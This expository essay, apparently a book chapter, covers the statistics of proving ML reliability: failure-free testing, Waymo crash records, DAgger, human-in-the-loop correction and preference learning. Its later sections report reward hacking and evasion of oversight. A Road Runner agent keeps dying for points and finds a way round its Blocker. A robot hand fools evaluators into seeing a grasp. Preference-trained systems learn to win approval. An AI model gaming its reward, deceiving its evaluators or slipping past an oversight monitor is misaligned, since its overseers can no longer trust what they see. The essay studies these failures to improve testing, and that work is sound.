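The arithmetic is simplest when the detector makes no errors at all. A detector with failure rate p gets a random frame right with probability 1 − p, and gets n independent frames right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence choose n large enough that a detector with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

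$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 requires the detector to process 2,995 frames without a miss, and a claim of at most one in a million requires about 3 million. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the approximation becomes 4.6.

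IEC 61508 includes a table based on the same rule. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints the table to criticise it. At 95 per cent confidence, the table's highest safety level corresponds to 300,000 failure-free demands for a system that acts only occasionally, or 3 billion failure-free hours for one that runs continuously. The rule also gives the size of a label audit. To show that the system and the label are both wrong on fewer than one in 1,000 of the frames where they agree, auditors have to recheck 2,995 of those frames and find no shared error.

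*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being better than the limit. Suppose 100 detectors take the 2,995-frame test, and 90 of them fail slightly more than once in 1,000 frames while the other ten never fail. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 will pass by luck, along with all ten good ones, so nearly a third of the detectors that pass will be worse than the limit.

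Good systems can also fail the test. A detector with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the claimed rate, would get through 2,995 frames without an error only 22 per cent of the time. Even a detector with a tenth of the claimed rate would fail about one time in four. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits one error, which for a claim of one in 1,000 needs about 4,740 frames. They have to fix the number of frames in advance, because a team that keeps adding frames until the result looks acceptable can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence in it.

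If testers repair the detector after it fails, they have to start the count again. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault fixed. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the repaired one to fail more often. The case for starting again is stronger for a neural network, because retraining it on the frames it got wrong can change its output on any other frame.

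Bensalem and colleagues observe that engineers of conventional safety-critical software can at least consider that a program might be perfect, whereas failures of a machine-learning model are too easy to find for that. For a detector, the failure-free test is therefore mostly useful for finding the smallest number of labelled frames that could support a claim about the failure rate. A real test will usually need more.

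Penquitt and colleagues' least labour-intensive labelling method takes just under 38 seconds of work a box. At that rate, labelling even the smallest number of frames, 3 million with one pedestrian each, would take about 31,500 hours, or 16 years of full-time work for one person. Their full procedure would take about 190,000 hours. A failure rate of one in a million is also not especially low for a system that makes 36,000 decisions an hour, since it would produce a wrong output about every 28 hours.

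### A test set with too few nights

The rule assumes that testers draw their frames from the operational profile. Suppose that a detector is wrong on 0.1 per cent of daytime frames and 2 per cent of night-time frames, and that 1 per cent of the test frames show night. The measured failure rate will be close to

$$0.99\times0.1\%+0.01\times2\%=0.12\%$$

If the cars then spend 20 per cent of their time driving at night, the failure rate in use is

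$$0.80\times0.1\%+0.20\times2\%=0.48\%$$

The detector, the labels and the error rate in each condition are the same, but the real failure rate is four times the measured one. More frames from the same source would narrow the uncertainty around the measured 0.12 per cent without bringing it closer to the real rate.

Testers who know the true share of night driving can reweight the results, but they need enough night frames to do this reliably. A test of 3,000 frames with 1 per cent at night has only 30 night frames. A detector that is wrong on 2 per cent of night frames has a 55 per cent chance of getting all 30 right, in which case the testers would see no problem at night. By the failure-free formula, 30 correct frames only rule out a night-time error rate above about 9.5 per cent. If a fifth of the driving is at night, errors at that rate would add 1.9 percentage points to the overall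 failure rate.

Testers know to look for problems at night, but Daniels and Tudor argue that it is very difficult to identify everything in a program's surroundings that it depends on. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after its engineers reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. Daniels and Tudor describe the change in operational profile as small. A street detector could similarly depend on, say, the reflective strips on one city's school uniforms, and the test set would not reveal this however many night frames it included.

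### Frames from the same clip

The formula also assumes that the frames are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. At 10 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames are five minutes of driving. If the detector misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, when she has moved only a few centimetres.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters, known as the design effect. If n frames come in clips of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same clip, the effective number of independent frames is

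$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Take 3,000 frames in 30 clips of 100, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 59, which is roughly two frames' worth of information from each clip. If the detector got all 3,000 right, a tester who treated them as independent would claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. Fifty-nine independent successes only support a claim of 5 per cent. (The correction strictly applies to the spread of an estimated error rate, so it gives only a rough answer for a test without failures.)

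To match 2,995 independent frames at this correlation, testers would have to label about 151,000 frames from 1,512 clips. Or they could label one frame from each of 2,995 clips, which takes twice as many clips but about a fiftieth of the labelling. The second plan is much more efficient for estimating a failure rate. A test report that gives only the number of frames omits the number of clips, which is more important.

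Correlation between errors also affects the danger to the pedestrian. Suppose that a detector misses 1 per cent of the frames that contain someone. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten successive frames is 10⁻²⁰, and in nearly every case the car will brake at most a tenth of a second late. If the misses always come together, the detector misses one person in 100 in every frame. Both detectors have the same failure rate per frame. Testers can tell them apart by scoring whole encounters, but each encounter then counts as only one case, however many frames it contains.

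A system that carries information from one decision to the next, as a pedestrian tracker does, can also have faults that appear only after a long run. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works 65,535 times before its counter overflows on the next run. At ten runs a second, the overflow would occur an hour and 49 minutes after the car started. A fleet of test cars could make any number of one-hour drives without encountering it.

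### From one decision to a ten-hour flight

Safety targets usually refer to hours of operation, not to single decisions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for software that runs continuously. They were engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their subject was conventional software of the kind that controls aircraft. If a program handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability that it fails at least once in t hours is

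$$P_{\text{sys}}(t)=1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx1-e^{-Ktp}$$

A target at the strict end of the range for life-critical systems is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

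A system that processes 10 inputs a second, the same rate as the pedestrian detector, makes 360,000 decisions in a 10-hour mission. The failure rate per decision therefore has to be 10⁻⁹ / 360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the 3/p rule, a failure-free test would need about 10¹⁵ labelled inputs.

Butler and Finelli considered whether testers could reach the target failure rate faster by removing faults one at a time and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.00077 with six removed. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and generously assumed that the trend would continue indefinitely. If so, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at the program's normal speed.

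Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system makes decisions rarely in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that makes one decision a day would need an expected 1.32 years of testing to produce its first failure, and one that makes ten a second would need 1.14 million years. They thought even the 1.32 years optimistic, because slower systems tend to do more work on each input. They also pointed out that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, so a test often takes much longer per input than the system does. The detector has a tenth of a second for each frame, but human labellers in the KITTI study took almost 380 times as long to label one box, even by the fastest method.

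A pedestrian detector doesn't have to meet this target frame by frame. Butler and Finelli's model counts any wrong answer as a failure of the whole system, but a car can usually tolerate a wrong answer in one frame. That is a reason to make the safety claim about the vehicle rather than the detector, since radar, tracking and braking can compensate for some of the detector's errors. But testers then have to show that the remaining errors are rare enough, and the number of labelled frames without an error no longer measures that directly.

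Civil aviation avoids the problem by not assigning failure rates to software. Its standard, DO-178C, does not allow safety assessments to treat software levels as failure rates, and Daniels and Tudor want other industries to be equally sceptical. Their examples are good reasons to distrust a test whose assumptions nobody has checked. But it is hard to see what would replace the statistics for a learned detector, because aviation's alternative relies on precise requirements, which the detector lacks. Zhao and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for this reason, and argue that machine learning makes evidence from operation more important.

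### Giving credit for evidence from before the test

Zhao and colleagues start from a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ in the failure-free formula and miles replace frames, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

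This calculation ignores everything engineers knew about the car before it went on the road. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. The test results then update those probabilities. An engineer might defend the statement "I am 90 per cent confident that we have met our target", but nobody can justify a complete distribution. Choosing a convenient curve that fits the engineer's statement adds assumptions about all the other possible failure rates, and these assumptions can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

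Conservative Bayesian inference, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses only the statement that the engineer can defend. Out of all the prior distributions consistent with it, the method selects the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. Let ε be the failure rate the engineers aimed for, θ their confidence that they achieved it, and p the rate they want to claim. If the test has no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A car just above p is slightly too dangerous to accept, and among unacceptable cars it is the hardest to expose by testing. Each mile without a death makes this possibility a little less likely. Working through Bayes' rule for 95 per cent confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1, the number of miles comes to

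$$n\approx\frac{\ln\left(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\right)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers but want to claim only that it is as safe. If they are 90 per cent confident before testing that they have met their aim, they need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If they are only 10 per cent confident, they need 476 million. The two methods require about the same number of miles when the prior confidence is a little under one half. Someone who was already 95 per cent confident would need no test miles, so the result depends heavily on where that confidence came from.

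The method also requires more miles than RAND's when the claimed rate, p, is close to the target, ε. As p approaches ε, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the mileage rises without limit, and no amount of testing will support a claim better than the target. The method also requires more miles than RAND's when deaths occur during testing. RAND estimated that showing a rate 20 per cent better than that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues assumed the 43 deaths expected over that distance and calculated that their method would need 79 billion miles.

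Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, one death raises the mileage needed to support a claim of parity with human drivers from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because "at least as good as the target" includes cars that are almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues set the physical limit at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, and the most pessimistic prior puts all the "safe" probability there. A death would be nearly impossible in such a car, so it counts as strong evidence that the car is worse than the target. If engineers could justify a narrower range for how safe the car might be, a death would add fewer miles to the requirement.

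To justify 90 per cent confidence in a learned system, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be as good as promised. They have in mind a car with a safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. There is no comparable record for neural networks that detect pedestrians. The figure of 69 million miles therefore looks realistic for a car whose safety depends mainly on the simple subsystem, but optimistic for one that depends on the detector.

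They also consider what happens when the car changes. Suppose that version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to claim parity with human drivers, and the company releases version B. If the engineers are certain that B is no worse than A, all of A's miles count for B. If they are 99 per cent confident, B needs another 19 million miles. At 80 per cent it needs 170 million, more than A did, because the engineers have only an indirect and rather weak reason to believe that B is safe. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. For a detector that its developers retrain regularly, the confidence that a new version is no worse deserves as much attention as the mileage. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add that redesigning a car after a fatal crash may make the earlier data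 obsolete.

### Counting crashes instead of labels

Mileage evidence has a major advantage over a labelled test because it does not need an expert to say what the correct output was. People can count crashes without knowing what the detector reported in any frame. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and a large record now exists for one company, Alphabet's robotaxi firm Waymo.

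Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

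| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, the category closest to the detector's job, where the benchmark predicts 93. For crashes with suspected serious injuries, a peer-reviewed study at about 56 million miles found 85 per cent fewer, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported. The reduction was 92 per cent in Waymo's edition at 170 million miles and 94 per cent in Waymo (2026) at 220 million. These are running totals, so each includes the miles of the one before and they aren't separate confirmations.

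Waymo produced all of these comparisons, although it publishes the data behind them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently checked the 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

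Teoh and colleagues had to return to human labelling to get this number. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report their crashes to the police, so the raw counts are not comparable. The researchers read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 22 per cent of the 736 incidents serious enough to count, including those they marked "maybe". They call the judgement subjective, and the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Still, whether a person would have reported an incident is a much easier question than where a pedestrian's box should end, and they had only 736 accounts to read.

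Waymo deals with under-reporting differently, by raising the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of these crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Choices like this one change the size of the reduction but don't reverse it.

Critics have also questioned the choice of human benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re and still under peer review, that also compared its cars with recent models. Bodily injury claims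 were 90 per cent lower than for the recent models and 92 per cent lower than for the whole fleet. This largely answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues regard the average driver as a legitimate baseline, but note that a crash rate below it does not make a system "safe".

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles, and does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS sample, nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. The sample contains only one crash with a pedestrian, so although the estimated rate is 76 per cent below the human one, the confidence interval runs from 97 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher. Waymo's newer figures on pedestrian crashes are much stronger but still rest on seven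 events. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published its mileage.

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost the 275 million that RAND required, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 report on the news site tucson.com, found one death in the federal records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo may have had little chance of preventing this, but the statistics for human drivers include deaths of the same kind. With one death, the classical calculation requires about 435 million miles. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and does not report them separately.

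A good crash record is also weak evidence about the detector, because it reflects the whole vehicle, with several kinds of sensor, and the people around it who brake and swerve to avoid it. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 could be in a car with an excellent record if another sensor detects most of the people it misses. The record would then be a poor guide to how the detector would perform in a car without that sensor.

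Finally, the record combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each, and it relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. The pooled figures are a fair way to judge whether the service has been safer than human driving so far. But under the rule Daniels and Tudor apply, a reliability claim holds only for the version tested. Waymo added about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that rate, one release would take about 16 months to reach 275 million miles without a death, and any change to the software before then would restart the count.

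## Expert correction during training, and what it leaves unproven

Developers often change a driving system by giving it more human judgements to learn from. An expert may show it what to do, take over when it goes wrong, or pick the better of two attempts. The hours this takes are limited evidence that the system is fit for use, because they mostly show that it behaved well while a competent person was watching and correcting whatever looked wrong.

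### Copying a demonstration

A network that only reports pedestrians has little effect on the next frame, but if it also steers the car, every output changes what the camera records next. Engineers call a program that turns observations into actions a policy. The simplest way to train one from an expert is behaviour cloning. Developers record the expert driving, treat the steering angle as the reference label for each frame, and fit a network to those labels as they would fit a detector.

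An expert driver stays in the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recorded frames show the road from there. If the trained policy steers a little too far left, the next frame shows the kerb closer than in almost any training frame. This makes another error more likely, and that error brings the kerb even closer. The policy has seen few examples of how to get back to the middle, because the expert rarely needed to.

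Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that two of them had proved earlier. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, and let each decision cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of the trained policy, and J(π*) is the expert's. If the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the frames from the expert's own driving, then

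$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it.

With an ε of 0.001 and a T of 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at 10 decisions a second, the bound allows an extra cost of 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. The cost of a run of 1,000 decisions can't exceed 1,000 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual cost may be lower. If the car goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers, it has a 63 per cent chance of going wrong during the run and spends an average of 368 of the 1,000 steps off course. That is still a bad result for a policy that would score 99.9 per cent on a labelled test of the expert's frames.

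### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert drives, and the developers train a first policy on the recorded frames and actions.
2. The policy drives, makes its own mistakes and gets into positions that the expert would have avoided.
3. For each frame of that drive, the expert gives the action that they would have taken.
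4. The developers add these frames to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

In the early rounds, the expert can also make a random share of the decisions, so that the first, poor policies don't spend all their time stuck in the same place.

The benefit shows up in a second bound. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and measure ε on the frames that the policy itself reaches. Then

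$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

With the same ε and T and a u of 5, the extra cost is at most 5 instead of 1,000. (The full theorem for DAgger adds a constant, and its ε is the error of the best single policy on the frames from all the rounds.)

The size of u depends on whether the expert could recover from the mistake, so the guarantee is weakest for the mistakes that matter most for safety. If the car has drifted half a metre, a good driver can correct it within a few steps and u is small. If the wrong action leads to a crash, nobody can recover, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

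Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A simple linear controller set the steering five times a second from a 25 by 19 pixel version of the screen. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because most laps were very similar. With DAgger, using about 1,000 labelled frames a round, the kart had stopped falling off by the 15th round. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, Mario trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one.

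These demonstrate the mechanism well, but the kart learned and raced on a single track. The theory also assumes a bowl-shaped error function with one lowest point, which holds for a linear controller but not for a deep neural network.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between the two methods is smaller than these bounds suggest. The reason is easiest to see by thinking about complete runs, with an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the copy would have agreed with the expert at every step of a run, it adds no cost. If it would have disagreed anywhere, it adds at most T. Let δ be the share of the expert's runs that contain at least one disagreement. The extra cost is then at most δT, and n demonstrations can bring δ down to roughly log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from.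 So for behaviour cloning

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\lesssim\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

This is linear in T and requires no expert labels on the learner's mistakes. Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that asking the expert for labels during training cannot improve on it in general. The earlier bound is still correct for a given ε, but these results change how much a developer can expect to learn from each demonstration.

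But the assumptions are demanding. The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which a linear controller with 475 pixels as input surely can't do for a human driver. It must also apply the same policy at every step and train with the logarithmic loss, a measure of error. If the expert's actions vary at random, the cost can grow with the square of T again. Foster and colleagues think that labelling the learner's own states probably does help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. The kart is probably an example.

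For testers, the most useful lesson is to measure ε on frames that the policy itself reached. The bound with u in it then holds, however the developers trained the policy. If u is 5, an error rate of 0.001 on such frames limits the extra cost over 1,000 decisions to 5. To get the same limit from frames of the expert's driving, the bound with T² requires an error rate of 5 in a million. By the 3/p rule, that means 600,000 independent frames without an error instead of 3,000. Recordings of good human driving are therefore an inefficient way to test a system that will do its own driving.

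### Blocking disastrous actions

In DAgger, the expert labels the policy's mistakes only after the policy has made them, which is acceptable in a racing game but not on a street. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a person could prevent every disaster while a system was still learning. Their systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Without human intervention, such a program has to cause a disaster, or something like one, before it can learn to avoid disasters.

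Two of the researchers took turns as the overseer for three Atari games, which they slowed down so that a person could keep up. For the first 4.5 hours of training, the overseer watched every frame. If the program was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer blocked the action, a safe one replaced it, and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions, and the Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed. In each game, a program without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes.

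| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but at 10 decisions a second, a rate of 0.0001 deaths per decision would still mean a death about every 17 minutes.

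An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed badly. Dying at the right moment made the game repeat part of Level 1, where points were easier to get, so the program could score more by dying. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. That position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then went through the 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, which nobody had noticed while the Blocker was doing well. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

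The perfect result in Pong still depended on the Blocker. After the program had mastered the game, it attempted the forbidden move in about one game in 80, and the Blocker stopped it each time. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to forgetting, since the attempts ceased only when they switched learning off and made the program always choose its most probable action. Someone watching only the screen would have seen no forbidden moves and might have concluded that the Blocker was no longer needed.

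They also worked out what this kind of oversight costs. The overseer's time is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where t is the time to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames that go by for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from a program that was already that good would take 111 days of continuous watching. The better the system is, the less an hour of supervision reveals about its remaining faults. A pedestrian detector that is nearly good enough to release would be at the expensive end of this scale.

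### Robots that learn from takeovers

Human intervention has since become a standard way to train robot arms. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built at Berkeley that starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations. The arm then practises while an operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse. The policy learns from both the operator's corrections and its own attempts. A separate network, trained on about 1,200 labelled images, uses the camera images to classify each attempt as a success or a failure.

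After one to 2.5 hours of training on most tasks, and six hours on the hardest, the policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on every individual task. Imitation learning averaged 49.7 per cent. In most of the comparisons it used HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, with the same number of practice runs and a similar number of interventions. It succeeded in 95 per cent of trials at clipping a cable into place, but only 29 per cent at inserting a memory card and 2 per cent at fitting a timing belt.

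The corrections seem to have been essential for the harder tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48 per cent on the memory card and to zero on a car dashboard panel, but stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan.

These results are impressive for robotics but only modest evidence of reliability. By the failure-free formula, 100 successes in 100 trials only rule out a failure rate above about 3 per cent. The robot assembled a complete IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, which only rules out a failure rate above 26 per cent.

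The company Physical Intelligence has used corrections on longer household and factory jobs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for two robot arms. The robots attempted each task many times, people judged whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert operator took over during some attempts. The developers then retrained the network on all the collected data and repeated the cycle. The final success rate was near or above 90 per cent on every task except folding varied laundry. On that task and on making espresso, the data from these attempts roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour.

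It is hard to tell how much of this came from the corrections. For box assembly, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. But the robots improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without any corrections, and also reached 97 per cent in a stricter T-shirt test without them. Amin and colleagues say that corrections are good for fixing large mistakes but not enough on their own, since taking over disrupts the task, experts are inconsistent, and they can't easily improve subtle qualities such as speed. Even so, the training procedure marks every human correction as a good action, so if an operator grabs a shirt badly while correcting the robot, the network learns to do the same.

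Interventions also distort any success rate measured during training. Luo and colleagues warn that their curves for HG-DAgger probably overstate how good the policy was, because the operator often stepped in and the attempt then succeeded. Suppose a policy succeeds on its own in half of its attempts, and the operator rescues 80 per cent of the rest. The recorded success rate will be 90 per cent, and it will rise if the operator gets better at rescuing, even if the policy doesn't improve.

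The solution is to test the finished policy without human help. Luo and colleagues did this. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares similar methods on five real tasks, also does it when measuring what each part of its own method contributes. But even an accurate log of interventions doesn't show what the system would have done without them. If a safety driver brakes two seconds before a possible collision, nobody learns whether the car would have braked a second later. A more careful driver lets the system reach fewer dangerous moments, which leaves less evidence of how it handles them.

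Supervision of this kind takes a lot of effort, since the operator usually has to watch, decide when to step in and make the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) proposes giving all three jobs to a second learning program, with the person as a backstop. This approach is much like Saunders and colleagues' Blocker and has the same weakness, because somebody has to validate the program that intervenes.

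### Choosing the better of two outputs

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Most people could watch two short clips of a simulated robot and say which looks more like a backflip, though few could work the robot's joints to make it do one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

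The usual way to turn choices into something a program can learn from is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r, and sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Developers fit a network, called a reward model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train a policy to earn high scores.

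The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time, and the prediction is the same if A scores −7 and B scores −8. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so the scale has no point at which outputs become acceptable. If one braking manoeuvre hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h and another hits her at 40, any sensible person would rightly prefer the first, but the recorded preference would not show that both manoeuvres are failures, whereas a reference label would at least let a tester count two errors.

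The formula also can't show whether a 73 per cent preference means that A is slightly better and people find it hard to tell, or that A is much better and many of them weren't paying attention. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 per cent chance of a random answer. A choice also depends on what the person can see. In OpenAI's account of the 2017 work, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

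The evaluators answered honestly, since the clips did look like a grasp. Adding more evaluators would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same picture. The developers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. An independent check could also have caught it, since the simulator recorded the object's position and a short program could have tested whether the object moved with the hand.

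This risk is greater in training than in an ordinary labelled test. When a labeller misjudges depth in a fixed set of photographs, the number of errors doesn't grow. During training, the optimisation procedure searches for whatever earns a high score, including any error in the evaluators' judgement that it can exploit. The same kind of search produced Road Runner's wait at the top of the screen. When a system is trained on people's choices, its high score with those people partly measures how well it has learned to win their approval.

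### Questions the system picks for itself

Expert time is expensive, so developers often use the system to select which inputs the expert sees. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes this approach, called active learning. A model ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much labelling each one is likely to improve it, usually putting those with the least certain predictions first. A person labels the highest-ranked inputs, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats until the budget is spent or the model is accurate enough. Christiano and colleagues used a version of this, asking people about pairs of clips for which several copies of their reward model gave different predictions.

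This can save a great deal of labelling, but it ruins the labels as a sample. Suppose a detector has processed a million frames. It is uncertain about 20,000 of them and wrong on 30 per cent of those. It is confident about the other 980,000 and wrong on 0.1 per cent. The true error rate is

$$0.02\times30\%+0.98\times0.1\%\approx0.7\%$$

An expert who labels only the uncertain frames will find an error rate of 30 per cent, more than 40 times the true rate. If the developers then retrain the detector until it gets all 20,000 right, the expert's record will show no remaining errors, but the 980 confident mistakes may all still be there. Those mistakes are probably more dangerous, because a car is likely to act on a confident output.

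Developers can't calculate the true rate from these labels, because frames outside the top of the ranking had no chance of selection. As with label audits, they have to add a random sample of the remaining cases. If they label one in every 100 of the confident frames, they should find about 10 errors in 9,800 frames. Each of those errors represents 100, so the estimate is around 980. This takes about 50% more labelling than the uncertain frames alone and is well worth doing, although 10 errors are too few for a precise estimate.

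### Why testers need their own data

A system's agreement with its training labels is weak evidence that it works, because the developers adjusted it until it agreed. Holding back some labels for testing helps only partly. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the overseer stops work only when the Blocker does well on decisions it did not train on. Those decisions came from the same few hours of play as its training data, so they could not include a trick that the game-playing program would discover millions of frames later.

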